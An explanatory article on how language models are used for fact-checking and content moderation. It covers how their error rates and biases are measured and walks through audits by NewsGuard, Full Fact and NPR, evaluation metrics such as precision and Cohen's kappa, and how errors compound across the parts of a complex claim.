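# Errors and bias in language models used for fact-checking and content moderation

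## How language models check facts and moderate posts

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies, researchers and ordinary users now rely on them to check facts and moderate posts, work that professionals used to do by hand. In automated fact-checking, a model receives a claim and returns a verdict on its truth. In automated content moderation, it receives a post and returns a decision, under the platform's written rules, to leave the post up, label it, restrict it or remove it.

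*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025), which describes one fact-checking system, uses the example of a claim that the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki's career began in 1989 and ended in 2011 because he fixed matches. To check this claim, a system has to find out what happened. Moderation requires a different kind of judgment. If someone on the social network Bluesky replies to a stranger with "Delete your account before somebody deletes you," a system has to decide whether the reply counts as a threat, mere rudeness or a permitted joke under Bluesky's policy, which has separate labels for threats and rude posts. Whether a post is true doesn't settle whether it breaks a rule, since a false claim may be allowed and a true statement can be harassment.

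Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, along with the writers' errors and prejudices. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Next, people or other models compare alternative answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Training usually favors true statements at every stage, but developers don't check every sentence for accuracy at any stage, and the model's knowledge starts to become outdated once training ends.

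### From claim to verdict

The simplest way to check a claim with a language model is to ask whether it is true, as users of X do when they tag the chatbot Grok beneath a post. Research systems divide the work into steps. According to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), early researchers settled on three: identify a claim, retrieve evidence and generate a verdict. Many current systems add further steps.

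Choosing which claims to check is a separate task, because much of what people post is opinion or joking, and much of the rest is too trivial to check. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes the pipeline used in CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks in which research teams build systems for the same data. The pipeline starts by detecting claims worth checking, then looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim, which can save the remaining work if it is a good match.

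A claim worth checking often contains several assertions. The one about Toyozakura contains at least four: that he was a sumo wrestler, that he fixed matches, that the match-fixing ended his career in 2011, and that the career began in 1989. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* writes a plain-language goal for each part, filters out the parts that nobody could verify, and treats the original claim as a conjunction, which is true only if every part is true. A wrong starting year therefore makes the whole claim false, even if the scandal is real. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the same model splits the claim and later gives the verdict, so a bad split can cause errors in every later step.

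The next step is retrieval, which means finding documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines this step as choosing a fixed number of documents, the ones most relevant to the claim, from a larger collection. Older search methods rank documents by the words they share with the claim and give rare words more weight. Newer ones turn the claim and each document into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compare those. The number of documents to search varies widely. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, has 5,183 research abstracts, while ClimateCheck, which takes its claims from social media posts about the climate, has 394,269.

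The model then uses the evidence to give a fact-check verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Two of the four datasets that Usmanova and colleagues used add a label for conflicting evidence. Some newer systems can also return to the search step after this. One of them, FIRE, can request another search depending on the model's confidence in its verdict.

In 2026 CheckThat! added a final stage, in which a system writes a full fact-checking article with citations. The DS@GT ARC team gave its model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the human fact-checkers' verdict before it wrote the article. This design is sensible because the task supplies the verdict, but a fluent, well-cited article doesn't prove that the model could have reached the verdict alone.

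### From toxicity scores to written policies

Platforms automated moderation long before they had language models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces the practice from spam filters and lists of banned words, through hash-matching, to the AI systems that Facebook described in 2017. Hash-matching compares an upload with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. EFF calls AI moderation "the new norm". Facebook's owner, Meta, is using fewer outside human moderators and relying more on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

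The best-known of the older classifiers is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

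Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a set of comments split evenly between toxic and non-toxic, unlike an ordinary comment section. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object to a comment, or that the comment is severe. Each site has to choose its own threshold, the score above which it acts. Perspective scores only the text, so a sentence gets the same score whether friends or strangers exchange it. Sites can choose only among ready-made attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity, and cannot give Perspective their own rules.

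Perspective will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Contributors to *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, already recommend a language-model feature that each community can adapt. The shutdown is a harder problem for researchers than for forum owners, because Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun the scoring. Perspective's results were already unstable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When another team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

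Developers build moderation-specific models, which many researchers call guard models, by further training general language models to classify content as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for instance, derives from Llama 3.1 8B, and the training data for WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, held 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

What comes out of a guard model depends on which one a platform picks. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compare four:

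| System | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | A safe or unsafe flag, with a hazard category from a list of 14 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Three yes-or-no answers: harmful request, harmful response, refusal; no category |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | A score for each category, such as hate or harassment |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | The probability that a text violates a policy written in the prompt |

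Llama Guard and WildGuard mainly screen chatbot prompts and responses, which differ from social media posts. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) presents Llama Guard as adaptable because an administrator can put a new policy in the prompt, such as a ban on all mention of cryptocurrencies, without retraining the model. The one direct test on a live platform's posts is *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), in which Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and ran a range of models on them. On a random sample, Llama Guard scored 0.14 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many violations a system catches with how often its flags are correct. The general model Meta built it from scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy did not close the gap. This result covers one guard model on one platform, but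 it gives buyers reason not to assume that a model sold for moderation will follow their own rules.

The alternative is a general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. The platform combines an instruction, the policy and the post into one input, q. The model estimates P(violation | q), the probability of a violation given that input, and the platform acts if the estimate passes its threshold. The input can include the account's username, which can signal race or gender.

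By 2024, OpenAI was advertising GPT-4 for content moderation, saying it could interpret long policies and adapt instantly to updates. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) tested it informally on racial slurs and concluded that language models were not ready. Models have improved since then, and the policies they must apply are long. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. When given only the labels' names and short definitions, models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. Replacing the rules with examples of past decisions worked about as well for Gemini 3.5 but required about three times as much money and time.

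Speed is the weak point. Gemma 4, the best open model in the test, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate, a million posts would take about two weeks, so a large platform would have to run many copies at once or send the model only some of its posts.

### Counting the mistakes

To score these systems, evaluators need a human judgment of each item, called a reference label, to compare with the system's answer. A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a permitted post that the system marks as a violation. A missed violation, or false negative, is a violating post that the system lets through. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags.

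Companies often publish figures that don't measure how accurate their moderation is. According to EFF, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content that Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. That percentage leaves out extremist posts that stayed up and counts wrongful removals as successes.

Precision depends heavily on how rare violations are. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break the rules, and its system has a recall of 90% and flags 2% of permitted posts. The system would correctly flag 9,000 posts and wrongly flag 19,800, so its precision would be about 31%.

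| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 divided by 28,800, or about 31%, so more than two flags in three are wrong. The system catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 2% of permitted posts. But permitted posts are so much more common that the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the system classifies about 97.9% of posts correctly. A system that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of violating and permitted posts, the same system's precision would be about 98%, so a precision figure means little without the proportion of violating posts in the data.

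The same pattern appears in real posts from Bluesky. Annotators judged 2.7% of the random sample of 1,000 posts to be unsafe. On that sample, Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55, so it caught about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 permitted posts. With the same instructions, it had a precision of 0.88 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled, 83.7% of which the annotators judged unsafe. The two sets also contained different kinds of posts, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap in precision. On the random sample, Bluesky's own system had a higher precision than Gemini 3.5, at 1.00, but a lower recall, at 0.12. That sample contained only 27 violations, so catching one more or one fewer would change recall by almost four percentage points.

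F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so Bluesky's system scores only 0.22 despite its perfect precision, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 3.5.

For fact-checking, which has more than two labels, researchers usually report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, weighted equally. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported and 20 are refuted. A system that always answers "supported" has an accuracy of 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 on supported claims and 0 on refuted ones, so its macro F1 is 0.44. According to Usmanova and colleagues, imbalanced data can make the same model's accuracy and macro F1 differ by up to 20 points.

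All of these measures treat the reference labels as correct, but people disagree about hard posts. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two raters each apply a label to 60% of items and agree on 70% of all items. If they labeled at random at that rate, both would apply the label to 36% of items (0.6 × 0.6) and both would withhold it from 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

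When a label is rare, raw agreement overstates how consistently people apply it, much as accuracy overstates how well a model performs. Two moderators who each flag 1% of posts and agree on 99% of all posts have a kappa of only about 0.49, because each has flagged just half of the posts that the other flagged. The two annotators behind the Bluesky labels had a kappa of 0.813, which is high for this kind of work. But both co-wrote the same study, so their agreement does not show that Bluesky's moderators or users would have labeled the posts the same way.

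## Measuring how often fact-checks are wrong

A fact-checking system's error rate depends on the design of the test. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put false claims from that June's news to 11 chatbots and collected 330 responses. The chatbots gave false information in 94 responses, gave no real answer in 38, and refuted the claim in 198. NewsGuard counts non-answers as failures, so it reported a fail rate of 40%. The rate is 28% if only false information counts as a failure, and 32% if non-answers are also excluded from the total.

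All three figures are correct, and the right one for a buyer depends on what happens to claims the system doesn't answer. A user who gets no answer may go on believing the rumor. A newsroom or platform can pass the claim to a person, in which case abstaining (declining to give a verdict because the evidence is insufficient) is often the best thing the system can do. But a system can also achieve a low error rate by abstaining on everything difficult. A test that allows abstention should therefore report both the share of claims that got a verdict (here 292 of 330, or 88%) and the share of those verdicts that were wrong (32%).

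### Which claims go into the test

Every claim in NewsGuard's audit was false, because the company draws them from a database of hundreds of false claims, as its staff explain in an article for Lawfare. A chatbot that rejected every claim would therefore get a perfect score. The audit measures how often a chatbot endorses a false claim, but not how often it rejects a true one.

Test sets built from fact-checkers' archives have a milder form of the same problem. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that 39 fact-checking organizations had rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true. Ordinary users ask about a very different mix of claims. Wack and Warren also collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which people on X asked Grok whether something was true. Where Grok gave a plain true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% of the questioned posts true. That figure relies on Grok's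 own verdicts, but the share was similar (50.2%) when a second AI service, Perplexity, judged a sample.

The mix affects fact-checking scores just as the share of violating posts affects precision in moderation. Imagine a system that correctly rejects 90% of false claims but also rejects 30% of true ones:

| | Test with 8% true claims | Test with 50% true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 80% |
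| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 3% | 25% |

Both columns describe the same system. Its "false" verdicts look almost perfectly reliable on the archive, but one in four is wrong on users' questions.

Several of the tests below are also limited to English, so they leave out most of what Grok's users write. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found that most prompts in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 were not in English.

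### How many labels, and how much of the answer

An accuracy score means little unless the reader knows how many labels there were. Random guessing is right half the time when the labels are true and false, but only one time in six on a six-point scale. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes a study that used a six-point scale to test 15 models on PolitiFact claims.

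Labels in the middle of the scale cause much of the disagreement. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge the posts behind 600 of Grok's verdicts, 200 each of true, false and mixed. On the true and false verdicts that Perplexity could resolve, the two systems agreed about 291 times out of 355, or 82%. Perplexity also resolved 167 of the claims that Grok had called mixed, and it judged 100 of those accurate. Counting all 167 as disagreements would bring agreement down to 56%. (The sample overstates the effect, since mixed verdicts made up a third of it but only a fifth of Grok's answers overall.)

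People also agree more when only the true and false labels are counted. Two human coders sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and they agreed on 84%. On the 72 replies that both sorted as true or false, they agreed on 99%. These coders only had to read Grok's answer, which is far easier than working out whether the claim was true. A tester who merges or drops the middle labels will get a higher score from the same system, partly by removing the hardest cases.

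Testers also have to decide how much of an answer to grade. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts a response as inaccurate if it contains even one verifiable error, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quote. About 30% of all responses failed by that standard. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Longer answers are more likely to fail this test. If an answer makes 15 separate statements and each has a 98% chance of being right, the answer has about a 26% chance of containing an error.

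Adding criteria changes the result even more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections in Forum AI's study contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Neither percentage measures whether the central judgment is right, which should matter most to a platform that needs a verdict on one claim.

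### When the answer is already online

A test can also mislead if the system had access to the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A published fact-check may be in the model's training data, or the model may find it with a web search during the test. The score then measures how well the model repeats a human's conclusion, and it may be much lower on claims that nobody has checked yet.

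DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compares Grok's replies under one X post before and after the post received a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate. The post, from June 2025, showed an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, and drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before the note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, although a few replies still called the footage real.

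The replies also varied, sometimes within the same minute, so a tester who asked only once before the note appeared had roughly a two-in-three chance of missing the problem. Asking each question several times takes little effort and makes a miss less likely.

Answers taken from published fact-checks are still useful to readers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes answered accurately and cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, which helps someone asking about an old rumor. Contamination is a flaw only when the tester wants to know how a system will handle new claims. Testers usually address it by using claims that have just appeared or by keeping the questions secret. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* explains that Google kept part of its factuality benchmark private to discourage developers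 from tuning models to the test. That precaution matters because Google's own model topped the leaderboard.

### Two bots and the human fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the largest study of real fact-checking requests. It covers 1,671,841 English-language requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and dealt mostly with politics, economics and current events. The total differs in other versions of the paper, with almost 1.4 million in the one that the news site Indicator covered and 1,555,275 in the September 2026 revision.

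The requests are not a random sample of what appears on X, so an accuracy figure from this data covers only posts that someone chose to question. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, which fits earlier results from professional fact-checkers and from crowds.

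Renault and colleagues first compared the bots with each other. On posts that both had rated, the bots agreed 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% of the posts one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. When two verdicts contradict, at least one is wrong, so the two bots' error rates must add up to at least 13.6%, an average of at least 6.8%. This minimum can be calculated without human judgment. The true average could be much higher, because both bots can be wrong about the same post.

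The team then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more than either bot agreed with them. The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests from their own software. These versions did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

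The study measured agreement, and some of the disagreement is over the boundary between "mostly true" and "misleading". The 54.5% figure for Grok therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong almost half the time. By the same reasoning, professional fact-checkers would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The measured error rate also depends on the reference label. An earlier draft scored the bots against Community Notes, and Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts flagged as misleading in the notes. X displays only notes that flag a post as misleading, so displayed notes can't be used to measure how often a bot wrongly rejects an accurate post.

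### How far human disagreement limits a score

If fact-checkers disagree with one another, no system can agree with all of them. A little algebra gives the upper limit on agreement, which isn't simply 64%.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a large pool of fact-checkers who would choose each label for a post, two fact-checkers picked at random agree with probability A = p₁² + p₂² + …. A model maximizes its chance of agreeing with a randomly picked fact-checker by always giving the most popular label, and that chance is then p_max, the label's share of the pool. For example, if three-quarters of the pool would choose "false" and a quarter "true", two fact-checkers agree 62.5% of the time (0.5625 + 0.0625), but a model that answers "false" agrees with 75% of the pool.

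If A is the chance that two randomly picked fact-checkers agree on a post, and p_max is the share who choose the most common verdict, then A ≤ p_max ≤ √A. The lower limit holds because A is a weighted average of the verdicts' shares and can't exceed the largest of them. The upper limit holds because p_max² is one of the terms that add up to A. The same limits apply to averages over many posts. With human agreement at 64%, the best score any model could reach against a randomly picked fact-checker is between 64% and 80%.

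Grok's 54.5% was therefore between 10 and 26 points short of the best possible score, rather than 45 points short, as a comparison with 100% would suggest. A model could also score above 64%, and so exceed the rate of human agreement, by learning the consensus, without finding anything the fact-checkers had missed.

Evaluators can get around the limit by testing only on posts where all the fact-checkers agree. Scores rise, and a wrong verdict on such a post is more clearly an error. But platforms are most likely to face complaints about posts on which the fact-checkers disagree, so a careful evaluator would report results for both groups.

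### What 100 posts can settle

A sample of 100 posts gives only a rough estimate. If each post counts as one independent comparison, the 95% margin of error around Grok's score of 54.5% is 1.96 × √(0.545 × 0.455 ÷ 100), or about 10 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 64%. Perplexity's 3-point lead over Grok is far too small to rank the two.

Renault and colleagues could still find a significant gap between bots and humans because they made both comparisons on the same posts. A hard post lowers both scores, and pairing cancels some of that shared noise. But pairing doesn't add detail about individual topics. Health and medicine accounted for about 2.5% of the questioned posts that Wack and Warren collected, so a random sample of 100 would contain two or three of them, which would reveal almost nothing about whether Grok was safe to use on medical claims.

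The September revision uses 188 posts and three hired professional fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report its figures as 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. The gap shrank from 9.5 points in the February draft to 1.4, enough to change a reader's conclusion from Grok being clearly worse than a professional to the two being about level. The human figure fell by almost five points, which suggests that the sample of posts matters as much as the bot. Even with 188 posts, the margin of error is about 7 points, and reducing it to 3 would take more than 1,000 posts, each checked by several paid fact-checkers.

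### Full Fact's tests on fresh falsehoods

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a way around contamination. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question just before publishing a fact-check, and asked again after publication. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

Most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok mistook an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances for a real scene from an arson attack in London. ChatGPT mistook a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for footage of a residential fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name, a date and the outlet that had supposedly posted it first. Such errors are especially dangerous because most readers take that kind of detail as a sign that somebody has checked.

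Full Fact lists 39 errors, 33 from before publication and six from after, but doesn't give the number of questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. A single entry can also cover several models, as with a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission that four models wrongly treated as real. The list does show what kind of claim these systems get wrong, since 27 of the 33 entries from before publication concern an image or a video.

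In the second round of questions, after Full Fact had published its fact-checks, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, but two Gemini models still described the Artemis image as real. Grok dropped a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. Grok's replies to the airport video varied a lot, so one answer before a fact-check and one after can't prove that the fact-check caused a change. The evidence is stronger when a chatbot cited Full Fact's article in its corrected answer.

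For the newer report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity had planned the report for mid-October 2026, according to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

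The results were much better than expected from the trial. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core falsehood behind some of the most sensitive questions. The recurring faults were subtler. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent from day to day, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

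In Full Fact's test, asking 22 questions daily for 70 days yields 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is plenty for measuring consistency, but repeating the same 22 questions for more days would not show how the chatbots handle other questions.

### The companies' objection

OpenAI and Google both disputed that Full Fact's trial reflected what their users see. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which is not the typical consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google's spokesperson said the trial had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" and that when Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". X did not respond to Full Fact about Grok's errors.

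OpenAI's point about links matters because most of the recorded errors concern pictures and footage. A model that can't open the file can only guess from the surrounding text. It should abstain instead, and a confident false answer is still an error, but a different kind from examining a fake and failing to recognize it.

Google's retest is weak evidence. The company ran it after Full Fact had made contact. By then, Full Fact had published many of its articles and the website could find them. Both the product and the available evidence had changed, so the retest can't show which of them improved the answers. The models also weren't all old, since Full Fact's list includes several errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation.

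A model can behave differently through an API than in a consumer product. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics from 0 to 100, through both the API and the consumer website. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave an average rating of 75 through the API, but 13 of 15 runs on the website returned 0. GPT-5.2 rated the claim about 20 on both. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings differed in the opposite direction from Grok's, at 15 through the API and about 36 on the website.

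Either the API version or the consumer version of a model can do better, so a company can't assume that its consumer product would have outperformed the API. In the study by Renault and colleagues, the API versions of Grok did better than the bot that people used. The consumer version can also change without notice. Between late October and mid-November 2025, Grok 4's average rating on the website rose from 33 to 71 while its API rating stayed at about 25, and xAI published no explanation. A buyer should therefore test through the same channel that the finished system will use, and repeat the test on a schedule. Full Fact's results matter more to a platform that builds on the API than to a casual user.

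### Why the propaganda test came out better

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported much more encouraging results, with chatbots debunking false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. NewsGuard supplied NPR with 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access.

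To count as a debunk, a response had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyze the premise or the sourcing accurately somewhere in the body, and reach the right conclusion. A response that met only some of these conditions was "muddled", and NPR counted it as a failure. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. But NPR graded the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence, so a response with a wrong date could still pass, whereas Forum AI would have failed it.

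Lenient grading can't explain the contrast with Full Fact's trial, and the designs differ in several other ways:

| | Full Fact's trial | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Mostly images and videos, supplied as links | Narratives put as text questions |
| Timing | Just before Full Fact published, then again after | Up to seven months after the narrative appeared |
| Access | API | Chatbots with web access |
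| Questions | Neutral | Half neutral, half misleading |
| Result | A list of errors, with no total | Share of answers that debunked the claim |

The two results are compatible, because a chatbot that is good at finding a published debunking can still be bad at producing one. Timing is probably the most important difference between the tests. NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every narrative when its test began, and the chatbots could search for whatever others had published. Full Fact deliberately asked its questions before it had written its own debunking. The type of material must matter too, because a web search is much better at finding reports about a monastery than at establishing where a shaky clip of a fire came from.

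Some of the contrast also comes from presentation, since a three-quarters success rate means that about a quarter of the answers failed. In the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), its January audit of 11 chatbots, NewsGuard reported as its headline figure that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NPR described a similar level of performance in its headline as surprisingly good.

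NPR was optimistic because it had included a baseline. It ran the same questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The equivalent failure for a chatbot was an answer that didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the ordinary links. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the narratives they covered, while Google's debunked most of theirs. This comparison is more useful than any error rate on its own for someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot or a search page.

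Google objected to this test as well. Its spokesperson called the queries "rare" and argued that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. The queries are rare in the sense that few people ask why Ukraine bombed a monastery, but the people likely to ask are those who have just seen the propaganda, and a wrong answer does them the most harm. The small sample is a more serious problem. The 180 answers (six chatbots, 30 questions each) concern only 15 narratives, all of them false and all in English. The data also date from July 2026, so the results don't cover any models released that autumn.

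## Why complex claims go wrong

Many political claims make several assertions in one sentence. Suppose a mayor says that the city's buses carried 12 million passengers in 2025, more than its trams did, because the council had abolished fares. The sentence contains a quantity, a date, a comparison and a cause. The causal claim also assumes that the council did abolish fares. A fact-checking system can make a different mistake on each of these parts, and one mistake can be enough to make the verdict wrong.

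### The mayor's claim, step by step

A system that splits claims has to turn the sentence into statements it can check separately. It might produce "the buses carried 12 million passengers in 2025", "the buses carried more passengers than the trams" and "the council abolished fares". All three could be true and the mayor could still be wrong, since the split has dropped the word "because". The tram comparison has also lost its year. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that would guarantee a split preserves the claim's truth. Failing to split a claim can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model treated a multi-part statement as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of the parts.

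The search may then return a press release that gives 12 million for the financial year, or a combined total for buses and trams. The pipeline in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* searches for the whole claim and starts from the title and snippet of the top result. One snippet is unlikely to cover both passenger numbers on two networks and the effects of a fare policy.

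Next, the model has to match passages to parts of the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) names several errors at this step. In an identity error, the system would use figures for another city's buses. In a predicate error, it would use the wrong property, such as the number of journeys instead of passengers. In an aggregation error, it would combine correct passages badly, such as by comparing the buses' total for 2025 with the trams' total for 2023. A later check can catch a bad combination. Identity and predicate errors tend to survive because the check can't restore a passage that the system never selected.

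The causal part of the claim is the hardest to judge. It is easy to find reports that passenger numbers rose after the council abolished fares, and a model that treats "after" as "because" will label the claim as supported. A claim can also mislead when every part is true. If the trams were closed for half of 2025, the buses did carry more people, but a listener would draw the wrong conclusion. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal methods, because they test whether a statement follows from the evidence, while people often infer more than the statement asserts.

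### How errors compound

If a system judges each part of a five-part claim correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five parts right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each part.

The errors mainly affect true claims. Suppose a system misjudges each part of a claim 5% of the time, independently, and accepts the claim only if it judges every part true. It will wrongly reject about 23% of true five-part claims. It will accept only about 4% of five-part claims with exactly one false part, because it has to miss that part and judge the other four correctly (0.05 × 0.95⁴).

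The five judgments share a search, a set of documents and a model, so in practice their errors aren't independent. A system that picks the wrong city can also get the quantity, the comparison and the cause wrong. The system would get all five parts right 95% of the time if the errors always fell on the same claims, and 75% of the time if no claim ever contained two errors. The 77% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, and shared causes usually raise it. But clustered errors are harder to notice, because when every part rests on the wrong city's figures, the parts agree with one another and the verdict looks well supported.

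Researchers have mostly measured this dependence between models, a related problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A second model will therefore often repeat the first one's mistake, which limits how much voting among models can help.

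Some kinds of mistakes about one part of a claim do more harm than others. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) splits 399 complex rumors, posted on Twitter during five breaking-news events, into 1,169 parts. Annotators labeled each part and marked the sentences that settled it. Only 8.3% of the parts were false, but 20.3% of the rumors were. The model, Qwen3-14B, did significantly better with split claims only when each part came with its own evidence. When the prompt repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong labels on the parts also did more harm than abstentions. If a system reports that it can't verify the tram comparison, the final step can still weigh the rest of the evidence, but a confident "false" may lead it to reject the whole claim.

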